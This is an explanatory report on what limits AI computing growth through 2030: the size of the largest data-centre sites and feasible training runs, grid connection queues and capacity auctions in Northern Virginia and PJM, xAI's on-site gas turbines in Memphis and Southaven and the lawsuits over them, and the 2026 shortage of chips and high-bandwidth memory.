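Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. The problem with power was time more than cost. Paying for new gas plants to run its H100s would raise a developer's hardware costs by only about 20%. By 2030 the increase would be about 40%, because each dollar's worth of chips would draw more power. But a new transmission line in the United States takes about ten years, new power plants wait an average of five years for a grid connection, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive.

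Epoch AI made its power estimate deliberately cautious by assuming that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, and Epoch AI thought suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead. Chip production is harder to speed up because a few companies control it, and new factories need a lot of capital and specialised staff. A developer that overcame the grid's limits could therefore find its training runs limited by chips instead.

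### The largest sites in late 2026

Sites have grown quickly since the study. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3-fold a year. The rate is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, its estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

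At the end of November 2026, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of computing equipment, or perhaps 1.7 GW with cooling. Amazon's New Carlisle site, the largest in mid-2026, was second by power, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times the computing power of the largest known site in September 2024, almost exactly the increase the trend implies.

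If every chip in Colossus 2 worked on one model at 40% of its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the site could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. It would then reach the low end of Epoch AI's 2030 range for a single campus four years early. In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools.

Growth looks slower over the next few years. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the trend around the start of 2028, partly because of Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, which it forecast would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Its newer estimate for Hyperion, in *Meta Hyperion*, is 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later.

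Electricity seems to be the reason for the later date. By September 2026, satellite images showed three of Hyperion's nine buildings complete, but Epoch AI estimated that the site still had no computers running. Epoch AI bases the 2028 date on two gas plants, with a combined capacity of 1,508 MW, that the local utility expects to finish by the end of that year. Meta began clearing land in December 2024, so the first 1.1 GW of computing equipment would have taken four years.

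Gigawatt sites can be built in about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines near Colossus 2 and took only 16 months to get from clearing land to 946 MW there. Hyperion's size alone therefore does not explain its timetable, but a larger site is more likely to need power plants that do not exist yet.

The other large projects would not keep the record on trend either. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin first among planned sites, with 2,263 MW of computing equipment by mid-2028. With chips as efficient as those projected for Hyperion, it would have about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. To keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the record would have to reach about 18 million by the end of 2028. A company would have to start a much larger site almost immediately to reach that, so the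 record will probably grow more slowly.

However, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP doesn't require the trend to continue. It would take about 11 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of top speed for nine months. The 2024 study's number is about twice as high, which corresponds to a run of around five months. If the largest site's capacity doubled each year, it would reach the range of 11 million by mid-2030. Hyperion and Fairwater together would have about that many by the end of 2029, but they belong to different companies. Hyperion alone could complete about 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, half of what Epoch AI thought feasible.

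Meta plans to go further with Hyperion, a campus that will eventually cost over $200 billion and need ten gas plants with a combined capacity of more than 7 GW, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. If Meta builds all of it, this one campus could have enough power for the full run, though Epoch AI projects that it will have only about 2 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2029.

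Hyperion's projected efficiency is also close to the fourfold improvement that Epoch AI assumed from better chips. Its projected 2,064 MW for 5.24 million H100-equivalents is 394 watts each, or about 470 with cooling. The Llama cluster's 1,700 watts per chip is 3.6 times that.

### Feasible runs and likely runs

Developers have not yet made full use of such sites to train a single model. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. Grok 4 was ahead of the fourfold trend when xAI released it in July 2025, as the trend then implied about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend holds, the largest run will reach about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, nearly three times Grok 4's total.

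Someone may have passed that level without announcing it, since developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI has inferred many of its figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it does not use that method for reasoning models, which now include most of the leading models. If Grok 4 still holds the record, training compute must grow 400-fold in four years, or about 4.5-fold a year, to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

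*AI in 2030* extends the original trend, projecting that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models, in clusters costing about $200 billion. A thousand times the compute of Grok 3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be more than twice the 2024 estimate. Both studies extend much the same growth rate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The cost is easier to check independently. At Hyperion's projected cost per H100-equivalent, 11 million H100-equivalents would cost about $160 billion.

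The report's most credible reasons for a slowdown include a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Developers may also decide that a larger run is a poor use of their chips. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggested that market pressure discouraged OpenAI from using the extra time and compute for a larger run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and thought OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, had probably risen.

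Those experiments compete with large runs for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers test many training methods at a small scale before they commit to an expensive run. Grok 4 shows the risk of scaling up too early. Its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Progress can therefore continue during a pause in record-breaking runs, while the electricity and chips that could support a much larger run are used for experiments and for serving customers.

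## Northern Virginia and the PJM grid: what happens when demand outruns supply

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but more than a quarter of what Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, sells in the state. Electricity is expensive to store, and it can travel only where power lines have spare capacity. Each region therefore needs enough power plants and imports to meet its peak demand, and enough lines to deliver the power.

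Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Loudoun County has about 200 of them in 30 square miles, according to the Central Pines Regional Council, a planning body in North Carolina. Dominion had connected 450 data centres by late 2025 and had contracts for about 47 GW more, S&P Global (2025) reported. By August 2026 the contracts had passed 53 GW, according to Oladimeji (2026). Blackwell (2025), in *Data Center Forecasting*, put actual demand for 2025 far lower, at 4.2 GW. Some of the contracts only authorise Dominion to start designing a substation, so developers may never build much of the 53 GW.

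### The steps to a connection

A developer first asks the local utility for power. If the site is too big for the utility's lines, the utility applies to the operator of the high-voltage lines, which in much of Virginia is also Dominion. Engineers then study whether existing equipment could carry the extra load at peak times. Dominion studies requests above 100 MW about ten at a time and caps each project at 300 MW, according to News From The States.

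In 2024 Dominion warned that these large sites could wait up to seven years for a connection (Energy Connects, *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*). The usual wait had been three to four years (Axios, 2024). The longer wait did not apply to projects Dominion had already evaluated.

After the study, the utility has to build a substation to lower the voltage for the site, and large transformers alone can take two years to arrive. Dominion (2026) describes a substation called Aphrodite, for a data-centre complex in Prince William County. Dominion presented the need for it in September 2024 and a design in October 2025, and the local electricity cooperative wants it running by the end of September 2027. The complex would draw about 11 MW at first and 92 MW in 2029, five years after the process began.

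New transmission lines take longest, about ten years in the United States by Epoch AI's estimate. A lack of transmission capacity caused Loudoun County's first serious shortage. In July 2022 Dominion announced that it could not guarantee power to new data centres in the east of the county, where its lines were full. It soon found room for some of them, but others faced delays until 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics.

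New power plants wait in a separate queue, for an average of five years nationwide, and often need the same overloaded lines. In Virginia, according to the environmental group NRDC (2026), the cost and delay of grid upgrades have pushed 10,000 MW of proposed plants out of the queue since 2018 and could hold up another 4,100 MW until 2030 or later.

### How the capacity auction works

Virginia is part of a grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM owns no power plants. To make sure there will be enough, it holds auctions in which it pays owners to have their plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity.

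PJM forecasts the peak demand for that year and calculates how much capacity would keep supply shortfalls to one event in ten years. It credits each plant with less than its maximum output, based on how reliably the plant is likely to run when the grid is under most strain. Owners offer their capacity at a price, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted plant receives the same price. Large customers can also earn the payment by promising to cut consumption on request. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt per day, a plant credited with 500 MW earns about $59 million for the year. Utilities and other electricity suppliers fund these payments and pass the cost on to their customers.

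The price was $28.92 in the last auction before 2024. The table shows the four auctions since then, with prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data-centre costs come from PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, which estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centres.

| Auction | Year covered | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost due to data centres | Reliability target |
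|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn (63%) | Met |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1bn | $7.3bn (45%) | Met, with nothing to spare |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4bn | $6.5bn (40%) | 6,517 MW short |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4bn | $6.3bn (38%) | 6,831 MW short |

The monitor disputes one entry. It counts the July 2025 auction as about 210 MW short, according to Utility Dive, an American trade publication.

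The data-centre share fell even though the data-centre load in PJM's forecasts rose from 7.9 GW for the first of these auctions to 21.5 GW for the latest, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The price cap probably explains much of the fall, since extra demand cannot raise a price already at the cap. Without the cap, which followed an agreement with the governor of Pennsylvania, the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, Utility Dive reported from the monitor's analysis. About $6.2 billion of the data-centre cost in that auction was for sites not yet built.

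### What the shortfall means

PJM (2026) expects to have 14.7% more capacity than peak demand in 2028/29, short of its 20% target. This raises the risk of a shortage in extreme conditions but doesn't mean there will be blackouts. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a longer-range study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year. PJM's standard allows one such day in ten years.

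The size of the shortfall depends on how many of the expected data centres open on time. In the July 2026 auction, PJM needed 0.94 MW of capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. The 6,831 MW shortfall therefore corresponds to about 7,270 MW of demand, or a third of the data-centre load in the forecast. If that third came late or not at all, PJM would meet its target.

The forecast looks too high. *Planning*, in PJM's 2025 annual report, puts growth in data-centre demand at up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. The IEA's April 2025 outlook projected that American data centres would use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an average of 27 GW for the whole country. Both could be right only if almost all American growth took place in PJM's region. PJM's figure is more plausible under Berkeley Lab's higher national projection.

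Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of new capacity to cover the whole gap, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think it may need to buy as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The lower total alone doesn't show why the forecasts fell. Developers may have wanted less power than they requested, in which case much of the shortage was never real. Or they may still want the power but be unable to open their data centers in time, in which case the shortage itself lowered the forecasts.

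### Why high prices have attracted few new plants

The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW of capacity from new plants and upgrades, down from nearly 2,700 MW a year earlier, even though an elevenfold rise in price should encourage companies to build power plants.

Part of the reason is that PJM's auctions have fallen behind schedule. PJM normally holds them more than three years ahead, but it held the last two less than two years ahead, which left most companies too little time to build a new plant. In its account of the December 2025 shortfall, PJM also cites the time needed for permits and construction, which faster grid studies cannot shorten. Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA.

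Investors also have reasons to wait. A new plant has to earn money for decades, but each auction sets the price for only one year. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this hesitation to uncertainty about how many data centres will be built and how PJM will change its rules. The price cap protects customers, but PJM acknowledges that it can reduce investment. The cap will also apply to the next auction, which closes on 15 December 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

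### New rules for large users

PJM has no queue of its own for data centres and relies on utilities to report how much new demand they expect. It tightened this process in 2026. For demand expected in the next few years, it now looks for firm commitments, such as a service or construction agreement, and utilities must ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere (PJM, 2026). This is the cheapest of the reforms and may have helped the most so far, if the lower forecasts are more accurate.

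The emergency purchase has yet to secure any power. PJM meant to start taking offers on 30 September 2026, but the day before, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, suspended the plan for five months. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that FERC objected mainly to how PJM would divide the cost. Under the revised plan, PJM would open bidding in March 2027 and sign contracts of up to 15 years, at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day (PJM, 2026). Areas where large users are growing fastest would pay most of the cost.

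FERC is also considering how grid operators should connect large users. On 16 November 2026, PJM proposed studying new data centres and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could stop a data centre and the plant meant to supply it from waiting in separate processes, but it would not speed up transformer deliveries or make lines easier to build.

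Texas acted earlier with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that makes new users of 75 MW or more pay for their initial study and disclose duplicate requests within the state. It also lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. By January 2026, the law had not yet shortened the state's long queue of large users.

Dublin went furthest in restricting new data centres. EirGrid, Ireland's grid operator, in effect closed the area around the capital to them until 2028. In December 2025 the Irish regulator adopted a national policy requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand and to get most of their electricity from Irish renewables. The earlier limits probably slowed growth, but they did not stop it, because companies with sites already connected could continue to fill them with servers.

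### Flexible data centres

A grid has to be large enough for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre that used less power in those peak hours could draw on the idle capacity without adding to the peak. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that the United States could add 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption. They would cut back for about 85 hours a year, and most of the cuts would be partial. PJM's region could take 18 GW if users gave up 0.5%, slightly more than the 16.4 GW of new data-centre load in PJM's latest auction forecast.

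The cost to AI companies looks small. OpenAI earns about $10 billion a year per gigawatt of computing power, so losing 0.25% of its output would cost roughly $25 million a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt of capacity in PJM's latest auction costs $119 million a year. On these figures, a developer would save money by agreeing to the cuts, even before counting the value of opening a site years earlier.

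The cost of lower reliability is harder to estimate. A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but a company that promises its customers 99.99% availability can be offline for only 53 minutes. To make the cut and keep that promise, it would have to move work to another region, pause training or run on batteries and generators. Blackwell puts the industry's load factor, its average demand as a share of its peak, at about 90% in Dominion's area, so operators there have little practice varying their consumption.

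Norris and colleagues compared each region's total demand with its past peaks and did not model individual power lines, so flexible demand may do little to help a site whose local line is full for much of the year. And if PJM's reserves continue to shrink, PJM would have to ask for cuts more often than past demand suggests.

Data centres can also disrupt the grid by cutting their consumption without warning. In July 2026 a transmission line failed in Northern Virginia and a large block of data-centre load abruptly disconnected, according to Oladimeji. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so they need cuts they can schedule and control.

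PJM has had trouble turning the idea into a rule. In 2025 it proposed a class of large users for whom it would not buy capacity, but dropped the plan after wide opposition from its members and others, Utility Dive reported. It has since developed a scheme, Connect and Manage, under which new data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to operate flexibly when supplies are tight. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes curtailment rules as part of PJM's wider response. The IEA recommends a similar exchange of faster connection for flexibility. It expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would make it much easier for them to cut their grid use briefly.

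### Household bills

There is strong evidence that data centres raise other people's bills in PJM. Monitoring Analytics attributes 46% of capacity charges over the four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centres. These charges added $11.11 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale electricity in the first half of 2026. A home that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. That figure excludes the cost of new lines, which Monitoring Analytics (2025) says all customers help pay for, and any effect on the price of electricity itself.

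But data centres do not account for most of the recent increase. Wholesale electricity in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The $11.11 equals 29% of that rise. A larger part came from energy prices, which were exceptionally high in January. Data centres may have caused some of that too, but total demand on the grid rose by only 2.5%. Many customers are also partly protected from the auction price because their suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

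The IEA argues that data centres don't have to raise electricity prices. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so in a region with spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower the average bill by sharing that cost. PJM no longer has that spare capacity. Elsewhere, the effect on bills depends on whether the data centre pays for the equipment it needs and stays long enough to finish paying.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. Bowring wants data centres to contract for their own new power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Either change would stop households from paying for data centres that might never open.

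Local opposition is growing over electricity bills, the data centres themselves and the power lines that serve them. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in 2026 that some large projects had already been cancelled and that states were considering new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums, Utility Dive reported. Local opposition can harm a project more than a lack of power-line capacity, because the utility can eventually build another line but a council may never grant permission.

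### Has the shortage limited AI computing?

So far the shortage has delayed and moved data centres more than it has prevented them. Dominion is still connecting sites in Northern Virginia, and its customers are expanding into other parts of the state, according to Blackwell. Two of the best-known AI campuses are elsewhere in PJM's region: Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. Many other large projects are outside it, in Tennessee, Louisiana, Wisconsin and Texas. Worldwide, data centres' electricity use kept growing quickly in 2025 despite the problems in their largest market.

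AI training is easier to move than most computing because it does not have to be close to users. The websites and business software hosted in Loudoun County depend more on fast links to customers and neighbouring data centres, so a power shortage there is a greater problem for ordinary cloud computing than for the next large training run.

Delays still matter for AI. A site that opens three years late misses three years of revenue, and by then developers may want newer chips that need different power and cooling equipment. If waits lengthen in most regions at once, developers will no longer be able to avoid them by moving, and total computing power will grow more slowly. The long queue in Texas and the spread of moratoriums make that more likely than it was in 2024. Some developers have responded by building their own power plants, as xAI did in Memphis.

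## xAI's Memphis site and data centres that generate their own power

In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a vacant Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, for its first large data centre. The data centre, Colossus 1, was running by July, after 122 days of construction, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, a compilation of permit and court documents. That summer the city's utility could supply only 50 MW from a nearby substation, so xAI installed its own gas turbines. Their total capacity was about 106 MW in mid-June 2024 and more than 420 MW, from 35 turbines, by spring 2025.

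The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power company, approved another 150 MW of grid power in November 2024, but delivery was slow because it required a new substation. A month later xAI announced plans for ten times as many chips, which would need 1,000 to 1,500 MW. The head of the city's utility told councillors that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem".

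In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The local chamber of commerce described them to WREG, a Memphis television station, as secondary emergency backup. By then xAI had been burning gas at the site for a year without a permit, according to *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines. The opponents appealed, but in December a county board dismissed the case because xAI said it had removed the turbines the permit did not cover. The board did not decide whether the turbines had needed permits.

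### A power plant across the state line

xAI repeated the method on a larger scale for Colossus 2, also in Memphis. In July 2025 a subsidiary bought land just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil-rights organisation filed in federal court, traces the growth of the plant there through emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator. The site had three turbines on 1 August 2025 and 27 by early January 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. Court filings put the number at 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By July there were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, as Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reported. That rivals the largest power plants in Mississippi.

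The company, which SpaceX bought in early 2026 and renamed SpaceXAI, has since agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 as a permanent 1.2 GW plant comes into service (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut down 11 of them by the end of August, according to Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*. The permanent plant will have a third less capacity than the temporary turbines had at their peak, so Colossus 2 will need grid power or more turbines to keep growing.

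### The dispute over permits

Under the US Clean Air Act, anyone building a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant must first get a permit and install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines didn't need permits. The regulator considered them mobile, because they sat on trailers, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. But federal rules treat a turbine as stationary unless it moves while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The US Environmental Protection Agency restated in January 2026 that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

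On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit. The ruling does not shut the turbines down. In *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Stan (2026) reports that Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but did not consider the court bound by it.

The federal government has sided with xAI in the NAACP's pollution lawsuit. In June the Justice Department argued that the suit threatened national security by seeking to cut off power to AI that the military uses, Mississippi Free Press reported. On 19 October the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case. By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the suit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP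 to kill pollution case against xAI*).

The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, which helps represent the NAACP. Nitrogen oxides can aggravate asthma, and ozone levels in the area already exceed the federal standard. As the number of turbines has grown, the estimate of what they could emit has risen to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These figures are calculated, not measured, so they don't establish how much pollution residents have breathed. Residents have also sued over the noise, which they say keeps them awake despite a $7 million sound wall.

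Much of this pollution is avoidable. xAI's 15 permitted turbines in Memphis could together emit 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that is roughly an eighth of the NAACP's estimate for the first 27 turbines at Southaven. There, xAI fitted catalytic filters to its smaller turbines but not to the larger ones. Filters take time to install, and the state's exemption let xAI run the larger turbines without them.

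### Why a company would pay more for power

xAI built its own plant because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on its timetable, and the cost of waiting would have been high. Take a site that draws 1 GW in total. At Epoch AI's prices it would cost about $30 billion, of which about $20 billion would go on servers and networks. If those last five years, they lose $4 billion of their value each year, or $11 million a day, whether or not they have any power.

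Running the site at full load for a year would take 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity. This would cost about $1 billion at $114.50 per megawatt-hour, the average wholesale cost in PJM's region in the first half of 2026. That is a quarter of the yearly cost of the servers. If generating power on site doubled the electricity bill, the company would pay an extra $1 billion a year, which is less than the $4 billion it would waste if the servers stood idle for a year.

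The lost revenue is larger still. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. That would be $10 billion to $12 billion a year for this site, in line with OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, opening two years early would bring in at least $20 billion, while paying double for electricity over five years would cost an extra $5 billion.

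This calculation slightly overstates the case for on-site power. A developer that knows its grid connection will be late can delay its chip order or install the chips elsewhere, rather than leave $20 billion of servers idle. The calculation also counts revenue rather than profit, and assumes that customers are waiting. But on-site power would still pay off at half the assumed revenue.

Fines are unlikely to change the decision. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which is about $45 million a year per violation. Cleanview estimates that 495 MW of data centre capacity could earn around $5 billion a year, so the penalty could be smaller than the revenue even if the court counted dozens of violations. The NAACP also wants the court to order the turbines switched off, which would be much more serious for the company.

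### Spare turbines and batteries

A grid spreads the risk of breakdowns over hundreds of power plants. A data centre that relies on its own plant needs spare generating capacity, because turbines fail, need maintenance and produce less in hot weather. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines.

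By that rule, the 1,775 MW at Southaven could reliably supply 1.0 to 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in November 2026 was perhaps 1.7 GW, including cooling. If both figures are about right, the site also draws on the grid, runs below full capacity or has a higher risk of outages than the IEA assumes.

Spare turbines cannot handle the rapid swings in AI chips' power demand. During training, the chips all pause together whenever they exchange results, so their power use repeatedly falls and rises. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than 50% of a data centre's rated capacity within a second. At a 1 GW site, a 50% swing is 500 MW, about the consumption of 400,000 American homes.

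A gas turbine can't change its output that quickly. When the load suddenly drops, the turbine spins faster, and its safety systems may disconnect it to prevent damage. When the load returns, the turbine slows and the voltage can sag enough to crash the servers. A battery responds in a fraction of a second. It charges while the chips pause and discharges when they start again, so the turbines can run at a nearly steady rate.

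Smoothing these swings takes a lot of power but little stored energy. A 500 MW swing lasting one second involves 0.14 megawatt-hours, about what five American homes use in a day. Batteries that keep a site running after a turbine fails need to store far more. The IEA's forecast of battery growth by 2030 suggests that batteries will become standard equipment at AI sites, including those on the grid, where sudden swings can disturb other customers.

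### How far on-site gas can spread

Developers plan to build 47 GW of on-site gas power at American data centres, according to the IEA. In April 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed land clearing or construction had started at only about one fifth of the projects, which is around 9 GW if those projects are of average size. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's full report, gives 70 GW proposed and 5.6 GW under construction. The larger total may include other kinds of on-site power, but by either count, work has not begun on most of what developers have planned.

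The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that range refers to turbine capacity, it could support about 9 to 21 GW of demand, because some turbines must be kept as spares. The agency forecasts that the world's data centres will draw an average of 53 GW more in 2030 than in 2025. On-site gas could therefore supply a substantial part of the growth, but most of the extra power would still have to come from the grid, which most operators prefer.

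The supply of turbines is the main obstacle. Orders jumped in 2025, and a buyer now waits about five years for delivery, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. A turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031. By then many developers would have a grid connection, even in Northern Virginia, where the longest waits were seven years. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site power is a faster route for data centres at scale. On-site power also worsens the shortage, because each site needs spare turbines, so a gigawatt of computing takes more turbines than it would on a grid with spare capacity.

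xAI avoided the wait by using whatever small machines it could get. Most of the first 27 turbines at Southaven produce between 13 and 25 MW each, and the company recently added eight converted jet engines, this time with state permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. A few companies can do this. If dozens try, they will compete for the same small turbines, and the price and the wait will probably rise.

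Companies that copy xAI will also find it harder to run turbines before they have a permit, now that both the Environmental Protection Agency and a federal judge have rejected the exemption. But waiting for a permit might not delay them much. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven in March 2026, about eight months after xAI's subsidiary bought the land. If xAI had waited for that approval before installing anything, it would have lost less than a year, much less than the wait for a new turbine or transmission line. The state approved the permit unanimously even though nobody spoke in favour of it at the public hearing. Companies face a greater risk in places where opponents can persuade a regulator to refuse a permit.

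### Nuclear and orbital proposals

Technology companies have also turned to nuclear power. Their conditional agreements to buy electricity from small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements depend on someone building the reactors, so they add nothing to the supply today. Contracts with existing nuclear plants, such as Amazon's in Pennsylvania, deliver electricity that the plants were already selling to someone else.

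Solar-powered data centres in orbit would need no grid connection and have no neighbours, but nobody has built one anywhere near the scale of Colossus. The International Space Station's solar panels, among the largest ever flown, produce a few hundred kilowatts at most, and a 1 GW data centre would need several thousand times as much.

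## The shortage of chips and memory in 2026

In 2026 AI companies could not buy as many chips as they wanted. In 2024 Epoch AI had expected electricity to run short first, then chips. But by late 2025 high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, was perhaps the tightest limit on making AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

### From wafer to finished chip

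Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 cm across. A factory prints the processor's circuits onto the wafer and cuts it into rectangles called dies. TSMC makes nearly all the processor dies for leading AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns.

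Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the memory. They stack memory dies to fit more of them next to the processor. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with thousands of tiny wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board could hold. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two processor dies to eight memory stacks this way. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about eight weeks before. A new order therefore takes months even when every factory has room for it.

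New factories take years to build, and manufacturers hesitate to start. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the supply of computing power, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built factories without customers to keep them about 80% busy. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers wanted more. Memory makers have run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where production takes place. Heim said only a handful of companies can build such factories, and all of them are fully booked.

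Packaging has been easier to expand. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, roughly five times as many.

### How the bottleneck moved to memory

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). As TSMC expanded that capacity, memory ran short instead. Newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the earlier H200. The four companies spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

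All three memory makers have effectively sold out. In December 2025 Micron's executive vice president called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

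Processor dies were easier to get, because the four chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced production in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers. That will become harder as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a more advanced process and AI takes a larger share of the most advanced factories' output.

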